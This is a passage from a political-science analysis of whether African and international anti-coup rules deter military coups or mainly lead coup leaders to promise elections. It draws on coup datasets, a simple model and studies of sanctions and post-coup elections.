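| No penalties | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Firm penalties, leader cannot stand | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
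| A promise eases the penalties | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| A promise removes the penalties | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Firm penalties, leader may stand | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 70 | 35 | 35 |

The strongest form of the claim that the rules deter coups corresponds to a move from the first row to the second. The claim that they change only what coup leaders say corresponds to a move from the first row to the fourth. The two claims lead to different predictions about most of what researchers can observe.

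| What to observe | If the rules deter coups | If they change only what leaders say |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Falls, most in countries that depend on outsiders | Stays the same |
| Share of attempts that succeed | Stays the same if outsiders affect only β | Stays the same |
| Share of successful coups with an election promise | Rises | Rises |
| Share of promises kept | High | Low |
| Effect of greater dependence on outsiders | Fewer attempts, and more elections after those that succeed | More promises but no more elections |

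The most useful evidence is therefore the number of coup attempts and the share of election promises kept, although a leader can keep the promise and still stay in office. In the last row of the first table, every successful coup leader holds the promised election, but about half remain in office and the rules have deterred few attempts.

The third row combines the two claims, with fewer attempts than without penalties but no promises kept. Bermeo takes a similar position, arguing that aid sanctions have reduced the number of coups but that the remaining coup leaders usually promise elections "precisely to escape or limit these sanctions." However, Bermeo cites Marinov and Goemans for the reduction, so this is not independent evidence of deterrence.

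The predictions are hard to test because researchers see what a coup leader does only if the coup succeeds. As Goemans and Marinov explain in their 2008 draft, outside pressure may prevent coups in some of the countries where it would have led the coup leader to hold an election. Those countries never enter the data on elections after coups, which makes the effect of the pressure harder to detect.

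### What the model leaves out

The model has a single plotter, but a real coup needs people to join it. In Baker and colleagues' model, a coup succeeds if enough people take part to overcome the regime's strength. Each participant gains b if it succeeds and loses k if it fails, so joining makes sense only if the chance of success is at least k/(b + k). When b and k are equal, that threshold is one half, and it rises to two-thirds if penalties halve b. Each potential participant then needs better odds and knows that the others do too, which makes the coup less likely to succeed. If everyone has nearly exact information about the regime's strength, halving b lowers the largest share of potential participants that a successful coup can require from half to a third.

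On this account, penalties aimed at β can also lower α, so the simpler model understates how much they deter. The evidence for this is limited. Baker and colleagues find that coup attempts have declined modestly in recent decades while the success rate has stayed fairly stable, so either the effect on α was small or something else offset it.

Officers can also disagree about what to do after they win. Goemans and Marinov describe how, after Turkey's 1960 coup, General Gürsel favoured a quick return to civilian government while some younger officers wanted to stay in power and reform the country. The side that wanted elections won. In Egypt after the 1952 coup, Muhammad Naguib and Gamal Abdel Nasser had a similar dispute, and Nasser, who wanted to keep power, won. The model includes such disputes in β. Foreign penalties might help the officers who want elections to persuade the others, but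 a junta might make a sincere promise and break it after a different faction takes control. An outside observer could easily mistake that for a promise the junta never meant to keep.

Coup leaders address people at home as well as donors. According to *How to sell a coup*, they have to justify both their right to rule and the way they took power, and an election can help. Some would therefore promise one even without foreign penalties. *How to sell a coup* also argues that leaders who overthrow elected governments are less likely to hold elections than other coup leaders, unless they have ties to US military aid. If so, an election's value depends partly on whom the coup removed, whereas in the model it depends only on what the median voter would choose.

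Some coup leaders intend to keep their promises. The model can represent one with a high t_m, say 0.9. This leader would hold an election even with β at 0.8, and the threshold would be 0.45 with or without penalties. The rules would neither deter the coup nor cause the election that followed, so a kept promise does not show that outside pressure worked. Better evidence would come from comparing coup leaders who depend heavily on outsiders with similar leaders who do not.

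## Evidence on whether the rules deter coups

If the anti-coup rules deter plotters, attempts should have fallen after the rules took effect, and fallen furthest in countries that depend most on outsiders. In Africa, the number of attempts per decade fell by almost half after 2000. But coups became more frequent again from 2020, while the rules were still in place, and it is unclear how much of the earlier fall the rules caused.

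### How many coups there have been

The most widely used list of coups is from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days, according to their data page. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* lists 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, half of them successful. That averages about 75 per decade, but the last of those decades had fewer than three dozen. By 2024 the total had reached 492, a figure cited in Le Rubicon's *La malédiction des coups d'État en Afrique* (2024). The increase of 35 in about thirteen years is only a rough guide to the recent rate, because Powell and Thyne also revise old entries.

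Nearly half of these attempts took place in Africa. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) cites 112 failed and 111 successful coups there from the same list, covering 1950 to the end of 2025. Powell and Thyne have since provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions, so these totals may change.

The list averages about four African coups a year for the four decades up to 2000, according to Daily Maverick's *Power Shifts*. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) gives counts by decade from Colpus, a newer dataset with a similar African total. The first three rows of this table use those figures.

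| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|
| Each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s | 37 to 44 | 16 to 26 |
| 2000s | 23 | 8 |
| 2010s | 21 | 10 |
| 2020 to 2025 | About 18 | 11 |

The last row includes the eleven successful coups that Yekple and Mitkov count. It also includes five failed attempts between 2021 and 2023, which Index on Censorship reports, citing Powell and Thyne, and failed attempts in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024 and Benin in 2025, which Africa Defense Forum mentions.

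If coups continued at the 2020 to 2025 rate for a full decade, Africa would have about 30 attempts and 18 successes. Successful coups are therefore back within their Cold War range, while attempts are still about a quarter below the old average. About 60 per cent of attempts have succeeded since 2020, compared with 41 per cent in the previous two decades. Most talk of a coup wave is about successes, but deterrence means preventing attempts, and the reversal there is smaller.

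### Studies that find deterrence

Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d'état*, counted 88 successful military coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012. Sixty-three took place before 1990, fifteen between 1990 and July 2000, when African leaders adopted the Lomé Declaration, and ten after that. The rate fell from about 1.7 coups a year before 1990 to 1.4 in the following decade and 0.8 after Lomé, so most of the fall came after the declaration rather than straight after the Cold War. Souaré attributes the fall to the AU's policy, helped by regional organisations, foreign partners and other factors.

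Souaré's figures leave out failed coups. Successful coups could therefore have become rarer because a larger share of attempts failed, even if the rules deterred nobody. Attempts also fell in the Colpus figures, which largely answers this objection. But comparing periods cannot separate the effect of the Lomé Declaration from the effects of other changes in Africa around 2000.

Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014*, used a statistical analysis of African coups to test whether the rules deter them. They found a meaningful decline in coups under the AU, larger than the one they associate with the end of the Cold War. Their analysis accounts for the number of democracies near each country, and the result for that factor was much the same whether they counted democracies within 1,000 kilometres, within 5,000 or across the continent.

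Powell and colleagues also found that the AU's apparent effect was no weaker in states where they expected it to lack leverage. They treat this as encouraging for the AU, but it fits poorly with the idea that penalties deter coups. If plotters feared losing aid and trade, those with little to lose should have been harder to deter. Perhaps officers cared more about recognition, which any suspended government can lose. Or perhaps the decline in coups had a cause that all African states shared. Nearly all of them belonged to the AU, so there are hardly any African non-members for comparison. The Lomé Declaration also came within two years of the AU's founding, and Powell and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether it would have worked under the old Organisation of African Unity.

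Wobig's dissertation, *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat* (2013), had a better comparison group. The dissertation, the basis of a 2015 journal article, covers eight regional organisations with a "democracy clause", a treaty provision that requires members to be democracies and lets the organisation suspend any that stop being one. Wobig found that from 1991 to 2008, states under such a clause were less likely than others to have a coup attempt, and their governments were less likely to fall when an attempt took place.

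The second result complicates Goemans and Marinov's argument that outsiders mainly affect what happens after a successful coup. It suggests that the prospect of penalties also keeps some officers loyal. Wobig's case studies of Honduras, Mali and Thailand partly fit this, since the coup leaders there considered the treaties when choosing their allies and public justifications. But the evidence varied widely between cases, and Wobig thought the clauses promising rather than decisive.

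Genna and Hiroi (2015), in *Do democracy clauses matter?*, compared coup rates across 40 regional organisations and concluded more confidently that the clauses prevent coups. But such comparisons can overstate the clauses' effect, because an organisation of settled democracies can easily adopt a clause, and its members would have had few coups anyway.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Governments choose which treaties to join, and this can bias studies of anti-coup clauses. If governments at low risk of a coup sign more readily, the clauses will seem more effective than they are. But Wobig also describes leaders of fragile new democracies who want outside protection against opponents at home. If these leaders are the most eager to sign, the treaties cover the countries most at risk and the studies understate the effect. Both patterns are plausible, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

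The timing of the rules also makes their effect hard to separate from that of the Cold War's end, the obvious rival explanation for the fall in coups. There were still many coup attempts worldwide in the early 1990s, so the end of the Cold War may have had a slower and less direct influence, through the elections that spread across Africa that decade. Lindberg and Clark (2008), in *Does democratization reduce the risk of military interventions in politics in Africa?*, studied 55 African regimes between 1990 and 2004. They found that democracies were about 7.5 times less likely to face an attempted military intervention than electoral authoritarian regimes, which hold elections without giving opponents a fair chance.

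If that difference is causal, the spread of democracy would have reduced coups whatever the AU did. Causation could also run the other way, because countries with obedient armies become democracies more easily. The anti-coup rules may also have helped some new democracies survive, in which case controlling for democracy removes part of the rules' effect from the estimate.

African economies also grew faster from the mid-1990s. Chin and Kirkpatrick describe an older "coup trap", in which poverty made coups more likely and coups kept countries poor. Faster growth would have weakened that cycle at about the time the rules were taking effect.

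Other regions provide a rough check on whether anti-coup rules deter coups. According to Chin and Kirkpatrick, coups in the Western Hemisphere and the Middle East have fallen from their Cold War peaks and stayed low. The Americas have the Inter-American Democratic Charter, but the Middle East became much less prone to coups without a comparable regional rule.

No dataset includes the officers who considered a coup and gave up because they feared sanctions. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers the world from 1945 to early 2026, lists 281 coup conspiracies alongside 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, but the conspiracies are only those that somebody discovered or alleged. A rise in recorded conspiracies could mean that more officers were plotting, that the police were catching more of them, or that presidents were more nervous.

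### What changed after 2020

In September 2017, Schiel and Powell (2017) noted in *Silent Guns* that Africa had gone two years without a coup attempt, and they thought the decline was gaining momentum. In hindsight, attempts had become less frequent, but the quiet years did not show that the rate was still falling. The Colpus figures imply an average of 2.2 attempts a year between 2000 and 2019. If attempts occurred independently at that rate, about 11 per cent of years would have none, or roughly two in twenty. Colpus records exactly two such years, 2007 and 2018.

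The last attempt before the lull took place in September 2015, when Burkina Faso's presidential guard, a well-equipped force of 1,300, tried to depose the interim government. The next day the AU suspended the country and imposed travel bans and asset seizures on the coup leaders, and ECOWAS drew up terms for their surrender. People from almost every part of society protested. The regular army then threatened to retake the capital, and the guard returned to barracks after brief fighting.

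Foreign governments and organisations condemned the August 2020 coup in Mali as quickly as the one in Burkina Faso, but thousands of people cheered the mutineers. The service chiefs neither supported the coup nor reversed it. Condemnation from abroad seems to have helped reverse the coup in Burkina Faso because the army there was willing to act on it.

Mali's coup was the first of eleven attempts that Chin and Kirkpatrick reconstruct one by one, ending with São Tomé and Príncipe in November 2022. Seven of them succeeded. The affected countries were disproportionately poor, were struggling to consolidate democracy, and had usually had other recent coups. These traits help explain where the attempts took place but not when, because most of these countries had also been poor and fragile in earlier years, when coups were rarer.

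Worsening insecurity fits the timing better. Okechukwu, in *The fragility of the African governance agenda*, notes that coup leaders in Mali and Burkina Faso pointed to deteriorating security, and that every recent coup up to August 2023 except Gabon's had a serious security crisis behind it. Chin and Kirkpatrick, more cautiously, think Islamist insurgencies may have helped cause coups in West Africa but not elsewhere.

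A coup can also follow an attack without being a response to it. On 21 March 2021, militants killed 137 people in western Niger, the deadliest attack in the country's history, and ten days later an air force unit tried to seize the presidential palace. But the attempt also came two days before the inauguration of Mohamed Bazoum, an Arab from the east. Chin and Kirkpatrick suspect that officers from the groups that had long dominated the army wanted to keep him out of office.

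Seven of the eleven successful coups between 2020 and 2025 took place in West Africa, but Chin and Kirkpatrick found little evidence that one coup directly set off another, and Naunihal Singh also rejects the idea of contagion. Neighbouring countries share insurgencies and economic troubles, which can produce a cluster of coups even if no officer copies another. Officers in Burkina Faso may have learned from Mali how little the penalties hurt, in which case the imitation resulted from weak enforcement.

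Russia's role as an alternative patron does more to explain why juntas survived than why coups began. Brewer warns US officials that juntas can use competing foreign partners to resist pressure. But Russian mercenaries reached Mali only in late 2021, after both of its recent coups. Officers who later staged coups in Burkina Faso and Niger could expect similar help, which may have made power look easier to keep. The prospect of Russian help would not explain the coup in Gabon, whose junta continued to cooperate with the United States on maritime security.

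### Presidents who stayed too long

Incumbents may have weakened the deterrent. Manirakiza (2016), in *Insecurity implications of unconstitutional changes of government in Africa*, argued that as coups became rare, probably because of the AU's tougher stance, some presidents turned to changing constitutions to stay in power. If presidents who felt safer from the army also governed worse, the rules could have reduced coups at first and encouraged some later ones. The data in the studies by Souaré, by Powell and colleagues and by Wobig end between 2008 and 2014, too early to show such a delayed effect.

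Richard Fosu and Christopher Nyinevi write in The African Mirror's *Africa's power grabs are rising* that leaders had tampered with term limits before the recent coups in Gabon, Guinea, Chad and Sudan. Guinea under Condé is the clearest example. But Keïta in Mali, Kaboré in Burkina Faso and Bazoum in Niger had not extended their terms. Chin and Kirkpatrick also found relatively little evidence that democratic backsliding triggered the coups they studied. Delayed harm from the rules is therefore a reasonable explanation for at most some of the recent coups.

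Public opinion may help explain why so many of the recent attempts succeeded. Yekple and Mitkov report that in surveys across 39 African countries between 2021 and 2023, 66 per cent of respondents rejected military rule, yet 54 per cent would accept a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Plotters who expect cheering crowds have less to fear from loyal units, which may be reluctant to fire on civilians. Surveyors had not asked about abuse of power before, so it is not known whether people had become more tolerant of coups since the years when coups were rare.

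### How much depends on enforcement

The AU kept suspending governments after coups. Fosu and Nyinevi found that it had strictly enforced its sanctions after 17 of the 20 coups they counted between 2001 and 2022. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* says that since 2003 the AU had suspended every country that had a coup except Chad. An officer planning a coup in 2020 or 2021 therefore had good reason to expect a suspension. If near-certain suspension were enough to deter plotters, the number of coups should have stayed low.

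The argument that enforcement has weakened must rest on how suspensions end. Amani Africa's *Coup d'état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies* contends that recent practice has restored the main prize of a coup, recognition as a country's legitimate leader. Okechukwu thinks the AU may have emboldened plotters by letting Sudan's coup leaders stay in the transitional government in 2019 and by not suspending Chad in 2021.

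The timing supports only part of this. Sudan regained its AU seat eleven months before the first coup in Mali, and nine of the eleven successful coups followed the AU's decision on Chad. But the elections that confirmed coup leaders in power in Chad, Gabon and Guinea took place in 2024 and 2025, too late to have influenced any coup before Madagascar's in October 2025, though they may encourage future plotters. Egypt had set an earlier precedent in 2014, when the general who led the 2013 coup won the presidency and the AU readmitted the country. The two years without an African coup attempt began the following year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each act of leniency soon produces more coups.

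*Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d'État* (2025) argues that the AU imposes and lifts sanctions consistently, based on its members' political interests and the principle of civilian control. A plotter who understood this would know that putting civilians in the government improves the chance of readmission. Consistent sanctions deter coups only if coup leaders must give up something significant to have them lifted.

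Heavier penalties have not clearly deterred more coups. About two weeks after ECOWAS imposed its sanctions on Mali in January 2022, officers seized power in neighbouring Burkina Faso. ECOWAS has the toughest sanctions in Africa, but its members had seven of the eleven successful coups between 2020 and 2025. Members of Central Africa's regional bloc, which according to Okechukwu has no instrument on governance, had two. West Africa also had more of the conditions that make coups likely, so sanctions may still have deterred some plotters, but the regional totals are not evidence that they deterred many.

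Counts of coup attempts in Africa allow a rough estimate of how much the rules might have deterred coups. Attempts fell from about 40 per decade before 2000 to about 22 per decade in the two decades after. If the rules were the only cause, they prevented about 45 per cent of attempts. Most of the other changes in that period, including growth and the spread of elections, should also have reduced coups, so the true share was probably smaller. The same method gives about 25 per cent for the years since 2020, but insurgencies and public anger were then making coups more likely, so the true share may have been larger.

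The rules therefore probably had a modest deterrent effect in the 2000s and early 2010s, though its size is uncertain and it was too weak to hold when conditions worsened. Nobody knows how much more a strict exit condition would deter, because no African organisation has applied one consistently.

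## Evidence on whether the rules encourage election promises

The rival claim is that coup leaders have learned from the rules to promise elections. If so, promises should have become more common since the rules appeared, outsiders should be more lenient toward juntas that make them, and juntas should be making them because of outside pressure. Promises have clearly become more common, and there is some evidence that they soften reactions, although they seldom prevent a penalty. The evidence that outside pressure causes them is weaker, because most of it concerns elections that countries held, not promises that juntas made.

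### How common promises became

Bermeo's list covers coups from 1958 to 2014 in countries that were then democracies, defined as scoring at least 6 on Polity, a scale of democracy from −10 to 10. Bermeo classified each coup as promissory or not based on the formal statement its leaders issued when they took power.

| Period | Coups in democracies | With an election promise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
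| 1958 to 1969 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| 1971 to 1989 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 1991 to 2014 | 13 | 11 | 85% |

Before 1990, 8 of 22 coups (36 per cent) came with an election promise. Bermeo's summary gives 7 of 21, one fewer coup than the list contains, but this hardly affects the comparison. If promises had been equally likely before and after 1990, a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in eighty.

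The rise seems to have begun before the rules did. Four of the five promissory coups in the middle row (Turkey in 1971 and 1980, Cyprus in 1974 and Pakistan in 1977) took place before Congress wrote the first version of the US aid restriction. With so few cases, the increase from a quarter to a half could be due to chance. But election promises were already familiar when the rules made them useful in a new way.

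Another part of the rise comes from coup leaders no longer proclaiming revolution. In six of the fourteen coups without an election promise before 1990, the leaders announced that the army would remake society through revolution. No leader on the list did so after 1990. Excluding those six, half of the earlier coups came with a promise, so the increase is from 50 to 85 per cent. The collapse of the Soviet Union may have discredited revolutionary army rule regardless of what donors and regional organisations did.

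Coups without a promise fell from fourteen in 32 years to two in 24 years, while coups with one rose from eight to eleven. The number of democracies roughly doubled between the two periods, so the yearly rate of promissory coups per democracy stayed about level. The rules may have discouraged plotters who meant to rule openly without affecting the others. Alternatively, coups may have become rarer for unrelated reasons, and most of the remaining plotters may have changed their announcements. The list of coups doesn't show which explanation is right.

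Bermeo's coding depends heavily on a junta's first statement. It counts Thailand's 2014 coup as non-promissory, although about a week after taking power General Prayuth Chan-ocha set out a plan with an election more than a year away. The list therefore understates how many juntas promised an election at some point. It may also miss the promises most likely to result from outside pressure, because foreign governments have had time to respond before juntas make these later promises.

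In *Coups, Justification, and Democracy*, Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka (2019) studied how coup leaders justified their actions, using data on all successful coups between 1975 and 2014, including those against dictators. Coup leaders began to cite democracy after the Cold War, but this justification had faded by the second half of the 2000s. Yukawa and colleagues attribute both changes to the rise and fall of anti-coup sentiment in other countries.

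On Bermeo's list, however, six of the seven coups from 2006 onwards came with an election promise. The two datasets cover different coups, which may explain some of the discrepancy. They also measure different things, since officers can say they acted against corruption or disorder and still promise an election. The written rules may have encouraged this combination. The African Union suspends a government installed by coup whatever its motives, so a junta gains little by claiming to have acted for democracy, but announcing an election date helps it meet the condition for ending the suspension. This is only a conjecture, but it fits Africa better than the idea that hostility to coups generally declined, since African leaders were tightening their rules between 2007 and 2010.

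### Whether a promise softens the reaction

Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues (2023), in *Our rule is only temporary*, studied whether promising that military rule will be temporary affects protests against the new regime and negative reactions from abroad. They built a dataset of the proclamations that soldiers issued after coups, recorded whether each one included such a promise, and tested the effect with statistical analysis and case studies. The sources they cite include SPEED, a Cline Center database of events drawn from news reports, and Joshua Goldstein's scale, which ranks one state's actions towards another from hostile to friendly.

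After the Cold War, coups whose leaders promised elections met fewer protests and milder international reactions than coups without such a promise. During the Cold War, promises had no comparable effect. The change fits the idea that the anti-coup norm made such promises valuable. But foreign governments often ignored coups during the Cold War, and in those cases there was no reaction for a promise to soften.

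Election promises began to reduce protests after coups in the same period as they began to soften foreign reactions, even though citizens are not applying the AU's rules or Section 7008 when they decide whether to protest. This suggests a wider change in what people expected of a new government, with the written rules as one part of it. The two effects may also be linked, because if a promise keeps crowds off the streets, soldiers are less likely to shoot at them and other governments have less to condemn.

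The comparison is also hard to interpret because coup leaders choose whether to promise elections. Officers who remove an unpopular president without bloodshed may be more likely to make that promise, and would have had a mild reception anyway. That would make promises look more useful than they are. The opposite bias is also possible, because officers who expect severe penalties have the strongest reason to promise something.

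Even if promises soften reactions, they do not usually prevent penalties. According to Goemans and Marinov, the European Union suspended aid after coups in Haiti, Burundi, The Gambia, Comoros, Niger, Sierra Leone and Pakistan in the 1990s. Bermeo classifies four of these, in Haiti, The Gambia, Niger and Pakistan, as promissory. The coups in Fiji in 2006, Honduras in 2009, and Mali and Guinea-Bissau in 2012 also came with promises and led to suspensions or aid cuts. At least eight of the eleven promissory coups since 1990 therefore brought a penalty. If a promise helps, it must be mainly by making penalties lighter or shorter.

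A vague promise may not prevent suspension. Five days after taking power in Pakistan in October 1999, General Pervez Musharraf said on television that the army would stay no longer than necessary, but gave no election date. The Commonwealth suspended Pakistan the next day. In Sudan in October 2021, Lieutenant-General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan dissolved the transitional government and a day later promised to continue the transition to civilian rule "once the crisis is over". Nation Africa's *Sudan coup* interpreted this as a signal that Burhan wanted better relations with the international community. The African Union suspended Sudan that week.

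After the 2006 coup, Thailand's junta gave an election date about a year away, and the United States withheld only a small amount of military aid. But Thailand was also a US ally, so the date may have had little to do with the mild response.

### Which coups draw a reaction

An election promise is more useful to a junta that expects a strong reaction from abroad. In *The International Community's Reaction to Coups*, Shannon, Thyne and colleagues (2015) counted the signals that states and international organisations sent to countries after coups between 1950 and 2011. They asked whether norms, such as protecting democracy, or material interests, such as protecting oil exports, explained who reacted.

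Coups against democracies and in wealthy countries drew more attention. States reacted mainly when a coup threatened a democracy, and international organisations reacted mainly to coups in Africa and to those after the Cold War. Coups in countries that traded heavily or exported oil did not necessarily draw more reactions, which Shannon and colleagues take as evidence that norms matter more than material interests.

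This pattern matches the triggers in the rules fairly well. A coup leader who overthrows an elected president in Africa should expect pressure from both states and international organisations, and has the most to gain from offering an election. All six African coups on Bermeo's list since 1990 came with a promise of elections.

However, the number of signals is a poor guide to how much they hurt. The United States made many statements about Egypt in 2013 while avoiding the one finding that would have cut off aid. According to *Contrary to recent reports, coups are not a catalyst for democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2016), Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states promptly offered the new rulers about $12 billion, roughly nine times Egypt's annual US military aid. A study that counted reactions would record many in Egypt, even though the junta had little reason to fear them.

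Thyne and colleagues found tentative evidence that during the Cold War, states' reactions had the strongest effect on how long coup leaders stayed in power, and that afterwards international organisations' reactions did. If coup leaders know this, they have a motive to offer those organisations what they ask for.

### Whether outside pressure brings elections

The best-known evidence on outside pressure is about elections rather than promises to hold them. Goemans and Marinov argued in 2008 that an "electoral norm" had come to oblige successful coup leaders to hold fairly prompt and competitive elections. They counted an election as competitive if the law allowed opposition, more than one party could take part and the leader's own office was at stake.

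In their 2011 draft, Marinov and Goemans reported that competitive elections followed within five years after 25 per cent of 167 coups between 1960 and 1990, and after 74 per cent of 43 coups between 1991 and 2004. In a revised version that a political science blog described in March 2012, two-thirds of the countries that had a coup after 1991 held such an election within five years. In the abstract of the published article, they claim only that a majority of coups led to one. Two-thirds is therefore a safer figure than 74 per cent, and it is still far above the Cold War figure of 25 per cent.

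To find the cause, they followed each country from the year of a successful coup until it held a competitive election or had another coup. They estimated how the chance of an election each year depended on several factors, including aid as a share of the economy in the previous year. The following table converts the 2011 estimates into changes in the odds of an election in a given year, meaning the chance that one happens divided by the chance that it does not.

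| Factor | 1960 to 1990 | 1991 to 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Aid higher by 10 per cent of GDP | No clear effect | Up 31% |
| Economic growth one percentage point higher | No clear effect | Up 5% |
| Former French colony | No clear effect | 2.5 times as high |
| Soldiers carried out the coup | Down 79% | No clear effect |
| Each further year without an election | Down 12% | Down 6% |
| Electoral democracy before the coup | No clear effect | No clear effect |
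| Higher income per person | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The link between aid dependence and elections after coups appears only after 1990, which supports the claim that international pressure encourages elections. Poor, aid-dependent countries might hold more elections after coups for many reasons, but most of these should have applied in the 1970s too. The difference after 1990 was donors' policy, which Goemans and Marinov argue changed for reasons unrelated to the countries that had coups.

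They estimate that moving from very low to very high dependence on aid raised the yearly chance of an election from 12 to 30 per cent. If those chances stayed constant, 47 per cent of the least dependent countries and 83 per cent of the most dependent would hold an election within five years. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because they compared countries two standard deviations below and above average. In the full sample, aid averaged 9 per cent of GDP with a standard deviation of 13, so the lower end of the comparison would be a country with negative aid.

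Former French colonies were also much more likely to hold elections after 1990. Goemans and Marinov suggest that France attached strong economic conditions to its help and may have threatened, openly or implicitly, to use force. Their result on growth fits less well. Growth made an election more likely, although a junta with a growing economy should find it easier to do without one, and they could not explain the result.

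Before 1991 a coup made no difference to aid on average, but after 1991 donors cut it by 20 per cent in the year of the coup. Countries that then held competitive elections were much better placed to recover the lost aid. Donors in this period seem to have rewarded elections rather than announcements of them. If they had restored aid as soon as a junta published an election date, the connection between aid and elections should have been weaker.

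These findings may not fully apply to the rules. The estimates stop in 2001, partly because China's growing role and the September 11 attacks changed what donors wanted. The study therefore mainly tests the effect of Western donors' pressure in the 1990s, before most of the rules described here existed. Juntas then had few other sources of money, which is no longer true.

In the early 1990s, multiparty elections also spread across Africa, where many of the most aid-dependent countries are. African citizens demanded elections whether or not their country had had a coup. The model includes a factor for former French colonies but none for Africa as a whole, so some of the apparent effect of aid may come from this wider trend. Donors also encouraged the trend, so its effect is hard to separate from that of aid, even in principle.

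How much coup leaders lose by holding elections is also disputed. In the 2011 draft, the coup leader was out of power after 76 per cent of the 29 post-Cold War elections for which Goemans and Marinov had the information, and foreign observers judged 82 per cent of 39 elections free of fraud. But Oxford University Press' article cites a study in which countries that had coups after 1991 gained, on average, less than one point on the 21-point Polity scale over the next five years. In *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization* (2016), Chacha and Powell examined coups from 1950 to 2010 and found that only 16 to 25 per cent of the resulting regimes were democracies by the fifth year, depending on the definition. Their figure includes the Cold War, when few such regimes were democracies. Still, outside pressure appears to have led to elections more often than to democracy.

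### Promises to citizens, officers and investors

Coup leaders had reasons to promise elections long before anyone penalised coups. After Egypt's 1952 coup, General Naguib said that the first measure would be to recall the previous parliament. On Bermeo's list, more than a third of coups before 1990 came with a promise of elections. That share gives a rough idea of how often coup leaders would promise elections with little or no pressure from written rules, although some of them were also trying to win US favour.

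Grewal and Kureshi's *How to sell a coup* starts from this domestic need and uses data on military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014. It claims that leaders who overthrow elected governments are less likely to hold elections, unless they have ties to US military aid. This claim is relevant to both explanations. Leaders without such ties may fear that the party they removed would win again.

The exception for US military aid is evidence that outside pressure matters. If elections served only to win over citizens and officers, ties to the Pentagon should make no difference. Grewal and Kureshi illustrate the argument with Nigeria in 1983, where the army overthrew an elected president and did not mention elections, and Egypt in 2013, where a presidential vote followed the next year. But the cases are thirty years apart, on either side of the end of the Cold War, so they differ in much more than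 US aid. The Gulf states' money also makes it less likely that Egypt's generals held the election mainly to protect American aid.

Other data do not clearly support the first half of the argument. Goemans and Marinov found no clear difference in how soon elections followed coups against electoral democracies and other coups. The studies may disagree because Goemans and Marinov included takeovers by rebels and civilians, while Grewal and Kureshi looked only at military regimes.

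Many citizens also want military rule to be temporary. In Afrobarometer surveys of 22 African countries from 2024 and 2025, most publics saw military intervention as a temporary means of resetting democracy, according to an analysis in the Journal of Democracy. A junta that made no promise to step down would disappoint many of its supporters. Such a promise can also help a junta legally. According to Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories Following Military Coups d'État* (2025), coup governments usually rule under a state of emergency, with wider powers than an elected government would have, and justify this as a temporary measure while they prepare the return to civilian rule.

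Fellow officers are another audience for election promises. After Peru's 1962 coup, General Ricardo Pérez Godoy wanted to negotiate with the elected Congress, but younger members of the junta wanted to change who sat in it, and the younger members prevailed. In a divided junta, an election date can keep the officers who want to return to barracks from breaking with those who do not. Outsiders may mistake this compromise within the army for a concession to them.

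Chacha and Powell offer an economic explanation. Coups frighten investors and trading partners. In Côte d'Ivoire, which had been stable until its 1999 coup, income per person fell by 17 per cent between 1998 and 2000. In a country that depends on trade and enforceable contracts, coup leaders may step down quickly to restore confidence, even if no government threatens sanctions. Chacha and Powell measured reliance on contracts by contract-intensive money, roughly the share of a country's money that people keep in banks rather than as cash. In their data on more than 200 coups, this measure and dependence on trade predicted democratisation far better than the usual factors.

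Chacha and Powell's economic explanation is a serious alternative to the argument about aid, but both could be right because they apply to different countries. The aid result comes from poor states that depend on donors, whereas Chacha and Powell's strongest cases are more developed economies. Mali and Niger are closer to the poor, donor-dependent states, so the economic explanation is of little help in understanding the juntas that African rules most often penalise.

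Sebastian Elischer, a political scientist interviewed in ADF's *Coups Rarely End With Smooth Road Back to Civilian Rule* (2023), thinks that domestic opposition can drive a return to civilian rule and doubts that international pressure often does. He is discussing whether juntas give up power, so international pressure may still lead them to promise elections, even if keeping that promise depends on domestic pressure.

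It is difficult to tell which audience a promise is meant for, because one sentence can reach all of them. The evidence best fits the view that domestic needs explain a substantial share of promises, perhaps the third to a half that would have been made anyway, and that outside pressure has made promises more common since 1990. How much more common is unknown, and the loss of revolutionary alternatives and the greater popularity of elections could explain much of the increase.

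### What direct evidence would look like

No study documents plotters choosing to promise an election because of a rule. Researchers infer the motive from what happens later. ACCORD argues that responses to one coup provide cues to future plotters, and Powell and Ben Hammou argue that coup leaders appear to be learning how to use the demand for elections. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither rests on evidence of what plotters knew or said to one another. Wobig's case studies come closer because they suggest that plotters considered a treaty when choosing a public justification, but they do not show that plotters added an election date because of it.

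There is better evidence that outsiders can change a promise once bargaining has begun. Under pressure from the OAS in 1992, President Fujimori replaced a slow timetable with an earlier and more specific one, and Mali's junta did the same under pressure from ECOWAS in 2022. But these leaders already held power. Moral hazard requires plotters to expect such a bargain before they act, and neither case shows whether they did.

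Records from before the coup would be the most convincing evidence. Plotters sometimes leave drafts of their takeover statement or messages to one another, and some testify at trial. If an early draft didn't promise an election and the plotters added the promise after discussing aid or suspension, that would clearly link the promise to the rules. Interviews years later are less reliable, as Naunihal Singh's experience with coup-makers showed.

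Researchers could also check which audience hears a promise first. If a junta gives donors an election date before it tells its own citizens, the promise is probably not meant mainly for those citizens. Researchers could compare messages to foreign governments with broadcasts in local languages to see whether the commitment sounds equally firm in both.

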